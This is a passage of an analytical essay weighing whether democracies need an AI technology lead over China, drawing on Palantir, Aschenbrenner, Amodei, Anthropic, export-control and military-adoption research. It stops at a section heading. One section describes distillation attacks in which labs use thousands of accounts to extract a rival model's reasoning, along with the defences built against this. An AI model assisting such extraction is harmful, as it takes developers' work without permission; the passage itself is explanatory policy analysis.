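# Must democracies be technologically superior for their values to prevail? The argument and its critics

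## The claim that values need technical power behind them

Politicians, defence companies and AI developers in democratic countries often argue that free societies can keep their values only if they keep a technological lead over authoritarian rivals. The argument is older than computers, but its advocates now apply it mostly to artificial intelligence and the competition between the United States and China. It bears on whether engineers should write software for weapons, whether Washington should let American firms sell advanced chips to Chinese buyers, and what a company or a government would risk by slowing down while a rival carries on.

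### Palantir's 22 points

The bluntest current version of this claim comes from Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis and military software to governments. In April 2026 it posted 22 short points on X under the title *The Technological Republic, in brief*, taken from *The Technological Republic* (2025), a book by its chief executive, Alexander Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* that the post drew 32 million views within days. In much of the book, Karp and Zamiska complain that the engineers most able to build military software are also the most reluctant to do it, and spend their talent on consumer apps instead. They have in mind Google's decision in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a military AI programme, after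 employees protested. Palantir took on the work.

The argument about power and values sits in points 4, 5 and 12.

Point 4 concerns two kinds of power. Hard power is the ability to get one's way by force or payment. Soft power, a term coined by the political scientist Joseph Nye, is the ability to get it by attraction, so that others want the same thing. Karp and Zamiska hold that events have exposed the limits of soft power, which they gloss as "soaring rhetoric alone". They argue that free societies need hard power to prevail, and that "hard power in this century will be built on software". In *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner objects that soft power was never mainly rhetoric, and that its most important component may be a reputation for competent policy. Point 4 therefore compares hard power with a weak version of soft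 power, although Drezner's point does not make soft power a defence against invasion.

A longer passage with the same wording, which Semafor carried, goes further than point 4. It criticizes a "cultural hesitation to openly pursue technical superiority" and cites Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, for the view that "the power to hurt is bargaining power". On Schelling's view, a weapon can shape politics without being fired because its owner can bargain with the threat of pain. But a small country with a few missiles that can reach a large one also has this power without being technologically ahead, so Schelling's idea supports having weapons more than it supports having better weapons than everyone else.

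In point 5, Karp and Zamiska write that rivals "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military technology. They argue that AI weapons are coming in any case, and that the open question is who builds them and for what purpose. International Intrigue's *The shock behind Palantir's manifesto* calls this perhaps the least controversial of the 22 points, since AI weapons are, by some definitions, already used in combat. Drezner likens the reasoning to a teenager's plea that everyone else is doing it. He thinks the better argument would be that AI greatly strengthens armies, a claim he finds plausible but still unproven. If rivals will proceed regardless, then both sides will have such weapons, and the question of who builds them is already settled. The harder question is how much capability a democracy needs against a rival that has some as well.

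Point 12 is about deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Nuclear states do this by keeping enough warheads safe from a first strike to devastate the attacker in return. Karp and Zamiska write that the atomic age is ending and that an age of deterrence built on AI will follow, but they do not explain in this point how AI would deter an attack. Spagnuolo (2026), writing for the NATO Defense College Foundation, suggests software that observes an adversary's entire digital activity and infers its intentions before its forces move, letting a state threaten to paralyse the adversary instead of destroying it. Two nuclear states can deter each other without either being ahead, because each can keep a retaliatory force that survives attack. But a threat to foresee and paralyse is most useful to the side that predicts better, so it would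 push both sides to seek a lead. Drezner rejects the premise, arguing that the atomic age is not ending and that an AI arms race would not make the nuclear one obsolete. The evidence so far supports him, since no nuclear-armed state has replaced its warheads with software.

### More qualified versions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a narrower and more careful case in June 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He considers democratic leadership in ordinary military technologies, such as stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, "highly desirable, but not strictly necessary", because a country that falls behind in one can make up for it in others. He argues that superintelligence would be fundamentally different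 because it would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could complete decades of weapons development in a few years.

He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the American-led coalition's technical lead in the 1991 Gulf War, which was perhaps 20 to 30 years. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He adds that a lead in superintelligence might even let its holder locate a rival's nuclear submarines and disable its arsenal before launch. Writers on AI call a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could impose its will on every rival.

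Aschenbrenner also wants the lead because developers may need to stop for some months to make sure that they can control systems much cleverer than themselves. They could do so with a lead of two years, but with a lead of only two months they would race. He calls a treaty to slow down together "fanciful", because either side could break it in secret and pull away. He would rather the United States win first and bargain afterwards. Once it was clearly going to prevail, it would offer its rivals a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference, and they would accept non-proliferation and common safety rules in return. He defends democracy itself modestly, saying that he does not know what the right values are but trusts free societies because they can correct their errors.

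This version of the argument depends entirely on a forecast of what superintelligence will do and how fast. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed the essay's predictions and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. The plan to win and then offer a deal falls into the political category.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, reaches a similar conclusion in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about AI's benefits for medicine and economic growth. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by default, and he expects it to improve surveillance and propaganda, which are tools of autocrats. He therefore argues that democracies would have to tilt the outcome themselves through an "entente strategy", named after the title of a then forthcoming paper from the research organisation RAND. A coalition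 of democracies would secure the supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to the same resources. It would use the resulting AI for "robust military superiority" and offer a share of the benefits to every country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off accepting the same offer. Amodei allows that the advantage might be only temporary, but hopes democracies could turn it into a lasting one, an "eternal 1991". The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is fundamentally flawed whatever one's ethics or geopolitics.

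By the time of his later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had kept the aim and added conditions. He still holds that the only answer to autocratic threats is, at some level, to "match and outclass them militarily". But on his list of the actors most likely to abuse powerful AI, democracies that are competitive in it come second, directly after the Chinese Communist Party. He would arm them "carefully and within limits", and he treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as illegitimate for any government. (In September 2026 he went on to call for the leading developers to slow their pace.)

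Anthropic has since estimated, in its policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026), that American frontier AI systems, the most capable general models at a given time, are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The paper focuses on compute, the chips and processing power that developers need to train and run these models. Anthropic wants policymakers to extend the lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028. It proposes tightening export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and stopping distillation attacks, in which a laboratory trains its own model on answers taken from a competitor's.

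Anthropic illustrates the stakes with two scenarios. In one, the controls hold, and what American laboratories release in 2028 reaches Chinese users in 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the interval to set rules and repair weaknesses in their computer systems, and their lead deters aggression. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, Beijing puts them to use faster than Washington does, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries. Anthropic wants to discuss safety with Chinese experts in either case, but believes such talks go best when the United States has a large advantage.

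Anthropic objects to the word "race" because, it argues, there is no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. It describes a continuing contest on four fronts: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. The company ranks intelligence highest but concedes that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by using them better. Its objection to "race" is in some tension with its expectation that an advantage in compute will compound into better algorithms and a durable lead. If leads do compound this way, the contest effectively has a finish line. Otherwise, democracies will have to keep renewing their lead of 12 to 24 months indefinitely.

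| | Technology at issue | Size of the lead | What comes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Military software and AI weapons | No figure | A new era of deterrence |
| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence | Two years rather than two months | A deal that offers rivals non-interference |
| Amodei (2024) | AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields | A clear advantage, perhaps temporary | Rivals give up competing and democracy spreads |
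| Anthropic | Frontier AI and compute | 12 to 24 months by 2028 | A continuing contest under rules that democracies shape |

All four expect authoritarian rivals to keep competing and treat the United States as the leader of the democratic side. None would leave the outcome to persuasion. They disagree about what it would mean for democratic values to prevail. Aschenbrenner's deal would leave the Communist Party governing China, so for him democratic values prevail if free societies survive. Amodei hopes for more. He thinks that if democracies control the strongest AI, free information might gradually weaken autocrats' hold on their own countries. Survival takes much less power than converting other countries, so showing that democracies need enough power to survive does not show that they need enough to convert others.

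Every one of these advocates also has money at stake. In *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, reads both the book and the 22 points as advertising whose message is that the government should spend a great deal on Palantir's products. The New Atlantis noted in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* that Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for advanced AI alongside his essays. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories whose supply of chips it wants governments to cut, though Amodei names AI companies among the actors that need watching. An interested party can still be right, so it makes sense to check the premises one at a time.

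### The argument in five steps

No advocate sets the reasoning out in full, but the four versions share a structure:

1. Authoritarian rivals will build the technology whatever democracies do.
2. A technical lead gives usable power.
3. Power decides whose values prevail.
4. A democracy that leads will use its power for democratic values.
5. Restraint therefore leaves those values undefended, and superiority is required.

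Restraint here means choosing not to build or deploy a capability, either unilaterally or on condition that the rival does the same.

Step 1 restates point 5 of Palantir's statement. It is a stronger prediction than it looks, because "whatever democracies do" implies that nothing the United States does affects how hard China tries. Aschenbrenner disagrees. In 2024 he thought that the Chinese leadership did not yet appreciate the importance of advanced AI, and he expected visible American progress to change that. On his account, China's effort depends partly on America's. If fear of American superiority drives some of that effort, the two countries are in what theorists call a security dilemma, where each side's attempts to make itself safer make the other less safe.

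Step 2 is a causal claim, which Aschenbrenner supports with the example of the Gulf War. Anthropic's remarks about adoption show why a lead in research might not be enough. Step 3 leaves unclear whether democratic values prevail by surviving or by converting others. A reader can accept that power decides whether a democracy keeps its independence and still doubt that power makes other countries democratic.

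The advocates differ most over step 4. Karp and Zamiska support it by claiming, in point 13, that no country in history has advanced progressive values more than the United States. Drezner, who attacks much of the statement, mostly agrees with them on this. But that record comes from governments that needed many soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Amodei worries that AI tools need so few people to operate them that a democratic government could get around the safeguards that have kept its army and intelligence services from turning on its own citizens. He thinks laws and oversight have to make step 4 true, but he does not conclude that democracies should stay unarmed.

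Since the conclusion depends on all the earlier steps, moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each of the first four an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all four together a chance of about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Advocates can fairly reply that protecting against disaster doesn't require certainty, and that 41 per cent is ample reason to act if the disaster is a dictatorship that no one can ever overthrow. But which action this justifies depends on which would actually protect against that disaster.

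### From defending values to outmatching rivals

The difficulty with step 5 depends on the distinction between superiority, parity and sufficiency. Technological superiority means a lead over a rival in militarily or politically important technology, large enough to change what each side can do to the other. Parity means neither side has such a lead. Sufficiency means enough capability to defend oneself or deter attack, whether or not the rival has more.

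The idea that values need power behind them is old, but its older form did not mention a technological lead. Blaise Pascal wrote in the *Pensées* (1670) that justice without force is powerless and force without justice is tyrannical. He wanted the two together, and observed bitterly that people who could not make justice strong had declared strength just. The first half of his thought is Palantir's point 4, and the second half is a warning about step 4. The demand for a lead is explicit in the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google head Eric Schmidt chaired. In March 2021 the commissioners warned that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. They said the competition in AI was also a competition of values, and urged the country to stay at least two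 generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

Hardly anyone disputes that values sometimes need defending. A democracy that cannot resist conquest will not keep its elections for long. But this means only that it needs enough power to resist attack, which may be less than the attacker has. An attacker is deterred when its expected losses exceed its expected gain. Suppose it values a territory at 100, thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of taking it, and expects losses of 70 from the war. Its expected gain is only 60, so it is deterred even though it is the stronger side. The defender could strengthen its position further by raising the attacker's expected losses or lowering its chance of success. Better technology than the attacker's is only one way to do this, along with allies, dispersed forces and difficult terrain.

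An advocate of superiority has to explain why sufficiency would fail. Points 4, 5 and 12 offer no explanation beyond the suggestion that deterrence itself is changing. Amodei argues that only AI of comparable power can counter drones, cyberattacks and propaganda that run on powerful AI, which is a case for parity. He then adds that each generation of AI can help design the next, so whoever is ahead may pull away and become very hard to catch. A democracy that settled for parity might then fall far behind. This is a serious argument, and if this feedback is strong and fast enough, it explains why sufficiency would fail. But it is a forecast about a particular technology and does not support the general claim that values need superior power. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this limit when he exempts stealth and hypersonic missiles.

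Another of Amodei's reasons is that even if several powers with strong AI held one another in check, each could use it to repress its own population, with no prospect of revolt. Sufficiency would not protect people who live under autocracy, and superiority would protect them only if the leading democracy used it to make the autocracy change how it treats them. The guarantee of non-interference in Aschenbrenner's deal would rule that out.

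Another argument for a technological lead is that it gives the leader time to be careful. This argument addresses the danger of an accident rather than a rival's victory. The lead reduces that danger only if the leader uses the time, as Aschenbrenner recognizes when he writes of giving up part of the lead for safety work. Two rivals who slowed down together would gain the same time without either being ahead, so the argument depends heavily on whether he is right that no such agreement could hold.

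Nobody can say exactly how much capability is enough against systems that do not yet exist. Amodei grants that nuclear deterrence may still work against a country with powerful AI, but thinks the stakes are "too high" to rely on it. But a government that is this cautious and cannot tell how much capability is enough can always find a reason to seek more. Its rival can reason the same way, and although both countries can have sufficient defences, they cannot both be superior.

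## From a technical lead to usable power

Step 2 of the argument holds that a technical lead gives usable power. This takes four stages: a country must invent the technology first, keep rivals from acquiring it, get its army and firms to adopt it, and use it to change the result of a conflict. A country can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. The British army put the first tanks into battle in 1916, but in 1940 the German army used tanks far better than its opponents did, even though many French tanks had thicker armour and bigger guns.

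### How far ahead American laboratories are

Inventing frontier AI takes researchers, data, electricity and above all compute, and the United States has far more compute than China. ChinaTalk's December 2026 article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese firms rent abroad. Anthropic cites a more lopsided comparison of company roadmaps, in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That comparison covers only each company's planned output for the year. It omits the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and the Nvidia chips that Chinese laboratories smuggle in or rent abroad. It therefore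 shows how far China is from replacing American chips, but gives little indication of how much compute Chinese laboratories have today.

China's strengths in other inputs do not make up for this. The country generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that electricity cannot replace missing chips. Nor have Chinese researchers gone home in large numbers: of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Concentrating compute could help China more. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that progress depends on the compute in a single project, and estimates that OpenAI has only 5 to 10 per cent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. The Chinese government could therefore offset part of the national gap by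 pooling its companies' chips.

The gap between the models themselves is much narrower. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one capabilities index, found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months over that period, and by seven months on average.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the best US models. CAISI assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). CAISI estimates the abilities that best fit the test results, then compares the two countries' best models over time. On its scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's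 GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

On tests that DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were only two months old, although the company conceded a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI estimated a longer lag, partly because it included tests that developers cannot see in advance. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 both scored 96 per cent on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 scored 44.

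This contrast helps explain why other analysts report near parity. In April Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent, citing a benchmark on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Scores converge once both models can do most of a test, so a model that trails by 3 per cent can still be half a year behind.

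The gap also varies by skill. Bloomberg Businessweek judged that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model (published in Spanish by El Financiero as *La IA china acorta distancias*, 2026). But in a British and American test of hacking ability that month, K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

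Other estimates concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best are Chinese. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag, on cyber skills alone, for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated that earlier open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

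| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, general index | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026, general index | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Shen | Kimi K3 and top American models, hacking test | 32.2 against 76.2 per cent |
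| Mint | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and an Anthropic model, one benchmark | About 3 per cent |

Even estimates in months depend on conventions. Models appear at intervals and rarely have equal scores, so an analyst has to compare a Chinese model with the American model scoring just above it, the one scoring just below it, or a trend line fitted to all the American models. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the trend line because the other two methods overstate or understate the lag. Release dates also hide part of the lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to Epoch AI's estimate of seven.

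The gap may now be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) describes Chinese laboratories under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, and gives a possible lag of up to nine months. That is still short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants by 2028.

### How the knowledge leaks

A seven-month lead looks small beside a sixteenfold advantage in compute, partly because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. According to an IFP calculation reported by ChinaTalk, past experience suggests that 16 times the compute should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If that rate held, a 24-month lead, the top of Anthropic's range, would require about 170 times China's compute.

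The rest of the difference comes from leakage. IFP estimates that distillation alone shortens the Chinese laboratories' lag by about six and a half months, though it based the figure on only a few experiments.

Developers have often given their knowledge away. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the much smaller OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, add that DeepSeek built small versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had released openly, and that Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques. They also expect theft, because the privately owned, networked data centres that hold AI models are easier targets than the classified facilities that hold nuclear secrets.

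Distillation requires only access to the stronger model's answers. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, notes that companies legitimately use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that a developer can target particular skills through its choice of prompts. In testimony to the Senate in April, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million and concentrated on coding. By September, according to ChinaTalk, Anthropic had attributed another 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a study of Chinese academic and industry papers, explains that the ability developers most want to copy is step-by-step reasoning, which is the most expensive to build.

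American laboratories have started to close this channel. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and screen for accounts that try to extract it. Anthropic reports early evidence that the amount extracted has fallen by 90 to 99 per cent, and OpenAI says that its testers' success in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. If those reductions last, Chinese progress should slow noticeably in 2027. But resellers in China run a grey market in access to Claude, Anthropic's model, and a model that writes software has to show its customer the code and the actions it takes. A rival can train on those without the reasoning, and run tests to check that the code works. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new defences.

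A rival can also learn from a model that it cannot copy. Until 2024, developers had improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. Researchers suspected that a model might also do better if it spent more computing power on each question, working through many intermediate steps before answering, but they did not know whether this would work at scale. OpenAI released o1, the first such reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. According to Arbel and Tokson, competitors still learned the most important fact, that the approach worked, and could shift their researchers and chips to it. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months later, in January 2025.

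Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which showing that something is possible helps others to do it. The name refers to the barrier that other runners soon broke after Roger Bannister did. One of the paper's examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, using limited public information.

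DeepSeek was still behind OpenAI after R1. OpenAI had already announced its next reasoning model, o3, in December 2024, and o3 scores about 147 on Epoch AI's index, while R1 scores about 139. But DeepSeek had avoided much of the work of finding out which ideas fail. Secrecy would not have prevented this unless OpenAI had also kept the product off the market.

Some technical leads have lasted much longer. To make the most advanced chips efficiently, chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits with light of very short wavelength, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, sells them. The US Air Force had a stealth aircraft in service by 1983, and China did not have one until 2017. Arbel and Tokson attribute such leads to factories, enormous investment and the unwritten know-how of the people who make the product. A competitor with a description of an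 EUV machine may still be unable to build one. AI methods spread more easily, through papers, customers' access to models and researchers who change jobs.

The comparison suggests that America's lead is durable in chips because they depend on EUV machines. Arbel and Tokson accept that chip design, lithography, data centres and power are the way to a lasting lead, although they object to treating it as a race. They also argue that o1 weakened the chip advantage by opening a line of progress that relied more on clever methods, where Chinese laboratories could innovate, not only follow. This seems overstated, because finding better methods takes experiments, and laboratories with more compute can run more of them.

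### What export controls have done

The United States protects its lead in chips mainly through export controls, and good evidence suggests that they hold Chinese laboratories back. Anthropic, which wants the controls tightened, cites executives at leading Chinese laboratories who name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint and blame the controls for it. Chinese companies have worked hard to get around them. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The Financial Times reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is possible because the law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

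The controls may also have longer-term drawbacks. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, warns that they could speed up China's efforts to make its own advanced chips and lead suppliers to reorganise in ways that put them beyond future controls. According to Lea, Chinese developers are already adapting their models to domestic hardware. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips for years before the controls began and still cannot make them in sufficient number or quality. The roadmap figures for Huawei support Anthropic's argument for the next year or two, but they don't show what will happen over a decade. Ding argues that the decade matters more if AI takes that long to affect national power.

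### The case for a lead that lasts

The best argument that the lead will last is the feedback loop that Amodei and Anthropic expect, in which more compute leads to better algorithms and AI does more of the research on its successors. The Council on Foreign Relations article, written after the American releases of April 2026, suggests that the gap may already be widening because American firms use AI to develop their next models.

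Even a lead that stays the same length could become more important. Suppose capability, on some measure, doubles every 12 months. A follower seven months behind has about two-thirds of the leader's capability. If AI research then speeds up for both sides, so that capability doubles every two months, the same seven-month lag leaves the follower with less than a tenth. The leader could also keep its best research systems to itself so that rivals couldn't distil them, but it would forgo the revenue from selling them.

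Arbel and Tokson doubt that the feedback from self-improvement will be strong enough to produce a permanent lead. Technologies usually show diminishing returns, each equal improvement in language models has required multiplying the compute, and they expect hardware and electricity to become the limits eventually. A follower would also begin to catch up once its own systems could improve themselves. Their evidence on returns is not conclusive, because it describes the effect of adding compute to a given method, whereas people hope self-improving AI will find better methods. But they are right that self-improvement has to be very fast to produce a permanent lead. If it is merely fast, the follower gets the same capability some months later, and the lead matters only if the leader can do something decisive in those months.

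### Getting armies and economies to use it

Ding's research suggests that a few months are far too short. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which can change nearly every industry. He argues that the countries that rose furthest spread such technologies most widely through their economies, and often did not lead in the newest industries. Spreading a technology takes large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local needs. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States trained more people to build and use machine tools and became the larger industrial power.

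The process took decades for every technology that Ding examined. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. Productivity rose only after they rebuilt their factories around small motors attached to individual machines. Ding found that electricity changed armed forces just as slowly, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons.

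In May 2026 Ding used this research to criticize Anthropic. Anthropic's *2028* had said that a government can field a model's new skill in targeting, finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms "in weeks, not years". In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, Ding objects that Anthropic bases this claim on a discussion of Ukraine, where engineers have cut the cycle of developing and testing weapons to weeks. He thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in Ukraine's drones. An army that can update a drone's software in two weeks may still need years to retrain its officers, rewrite its procedures and buy enough of the new equipment.

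The two sides are partly describing different things. Finding software vulnerabilities takes a small team and a model, not new factories or troops. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, using its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. So "weeks" is plausible for cyber operations, where Kimi K3 also trailed the American models badly. Anthropic gives no comparable evidence for targeting or drone swarms.

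Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States. Anthropic fears that it would, and that this would make up for China's weaker models. By Ding's figures, Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and the People's Liberation Army uses civilian technology less efficiently than the US military does. If Ding is right, the United States has an advantage that does not depend on keeping its models secret, and a Chinese laboratory catching up would be less dangerous than Anthropic supposes.

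Price affects adoption as well. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most produced one that worked completely. The work cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. El Financiero also describes an American start-up, Polsia, that cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder would use Anthropic's models if cost were no concern. For tasks like these, a cheap model from half a year ago is good enough, and being at the frontier adds little. (OpenAI's budget model did the same job for $4.35, so the low prices are not peculiar to China.)

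Defenders of a fast timetable reply that AI may break the historical pattern. People had to redesign factories to use electricity, but an AI system able to do the work of engineers and managers could plan its own introduction, write the software to connect it to older systems, and train the staff. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would make such systems arrive sooner. One reader of Ding's newsletter complained that he dismisses this in a sentence. His reply is longer than that, but still brief. He cites OpenAI's attempt to build a software product without handwritten code. Three engineers had to redesign their own jobs and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. He argues that a large army would find the same adjustment much harder.

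That experiment shows the limits of one generation of models, and later ones may do their own cleanup. The stronger reason to expect delay is that much of military adoption is physical or political. Factories have to produce the drones, soldiers have to train with them, and legislatures have to fund them. AI could speed up each of these steps. If adoption took five years instead of 30, a two-year lead would matter, but a seven-month lead would still be short in comparison.

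### What a lead does in a war

Once both sides have adopted a technology, the outcome still depends on how they fight. The political scientist Stephen Biddle made the best-known case for this in *Military Power* (2004). He argued that the decisive factor in land warfare since 1918 has been a way of using forces that he calls the modern system. Attackers advance in small, dispersed units, using cover and supporting fire to keep the enemy from shooting back. Defenders spread their positions far back from the front and hold troops in reserve. Improvements in firepower mainly hurt armies that do this badly, because armies that do it well expose little to the enemy's weapons, however advanced they are.

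Biddle tested the theory with statistics on past wars, computer simulations and three battles. In March 1918 the German army broke through British lines although the weapons of the time favoured the defence. In July 1944, during Operation Goodwood in Normandy, the British had far more tanks and aircraft but failed to break through a deep German defence. His third case was the Gulf War of 1991, which Aschenbrenner uses to show what a technological lead can do. Biddle accepts that American technology mattered a great deal, but argues that it did so only in combination with Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions and a failure to post sentries. When analysts simulated one of the war's main tank battles with those mistakes corrected and American technology unchanged, American losses rose sharply. If Biddle is right, the 31 lost tanks are a poor guide to what a similar lead would achieve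 against a competent army.

The war in Ukraine is the best current test. Biddle argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that it resembled the world wars more than a revolution in warfare, because attacks with similar equipment succeeded against thin defences and failed against deep ones. Drones have become far more important since then. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's explosive-carrying drones missed their targets, depending on the sector and the operators' skill. The damage drones have done is evidence against the view that technology changes little, but their miss rate supports Biddle's emphasis on how soldiers use it.

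Writers agree less about AI in these weapons. Arbel and Tokson write that both armies use drones that can identify and destroy a target without a person's explicit permission, whereas Ding, in ChinAI, points to many problems that engineers must solve before such drones can work on a large scale. Both can be right if these drones exist but remain a small share of the total. Neither army has kept a technical advantage for long. Where one side can field a new device within weeks, the other can often copy it within months. For example, when jamming cut the radio links to drones, Russian units began to guide some of them through long fibre-optic cables, and Ukrainian units soon did the same.

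Biddle's theory covers land battles between conventional armies, so it does not rule out Aschenbrenner's more extreme possibility, in which superintelligence finds and disables a rival's nuclear weapons before launch. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a very large lead in AI would allow neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, while the defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect their controls from any network and find other ways to deliver them.

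The odds also favour the defender. Suppose a country has 100 warheads and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker would more likely than not face retaliation by at least one. An AI system much cleverer than people might find a weakness common to all 100, which would make complete success more likely, but its owner would have to trust a plan nobody had tried. Fearon concludes that a country with a huge AI-driven advantage in wealth and conventional arms still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal. Under his argument, a lead could still matter in cyber operations, or in a limited war over a third country for which neither side would risk its own cities.

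## From power to values that prevail

Step 3 of the argument is that power decides whose values prevail. Even if a technical lead gives a democracy usable power, this step is ambiguous, because advocates use "prevail" for at least four outcomes: the democracy survives, its allies survive, international rules come to reflect its values, or other countries adopt those values themselves.

### How much power each outcome takes

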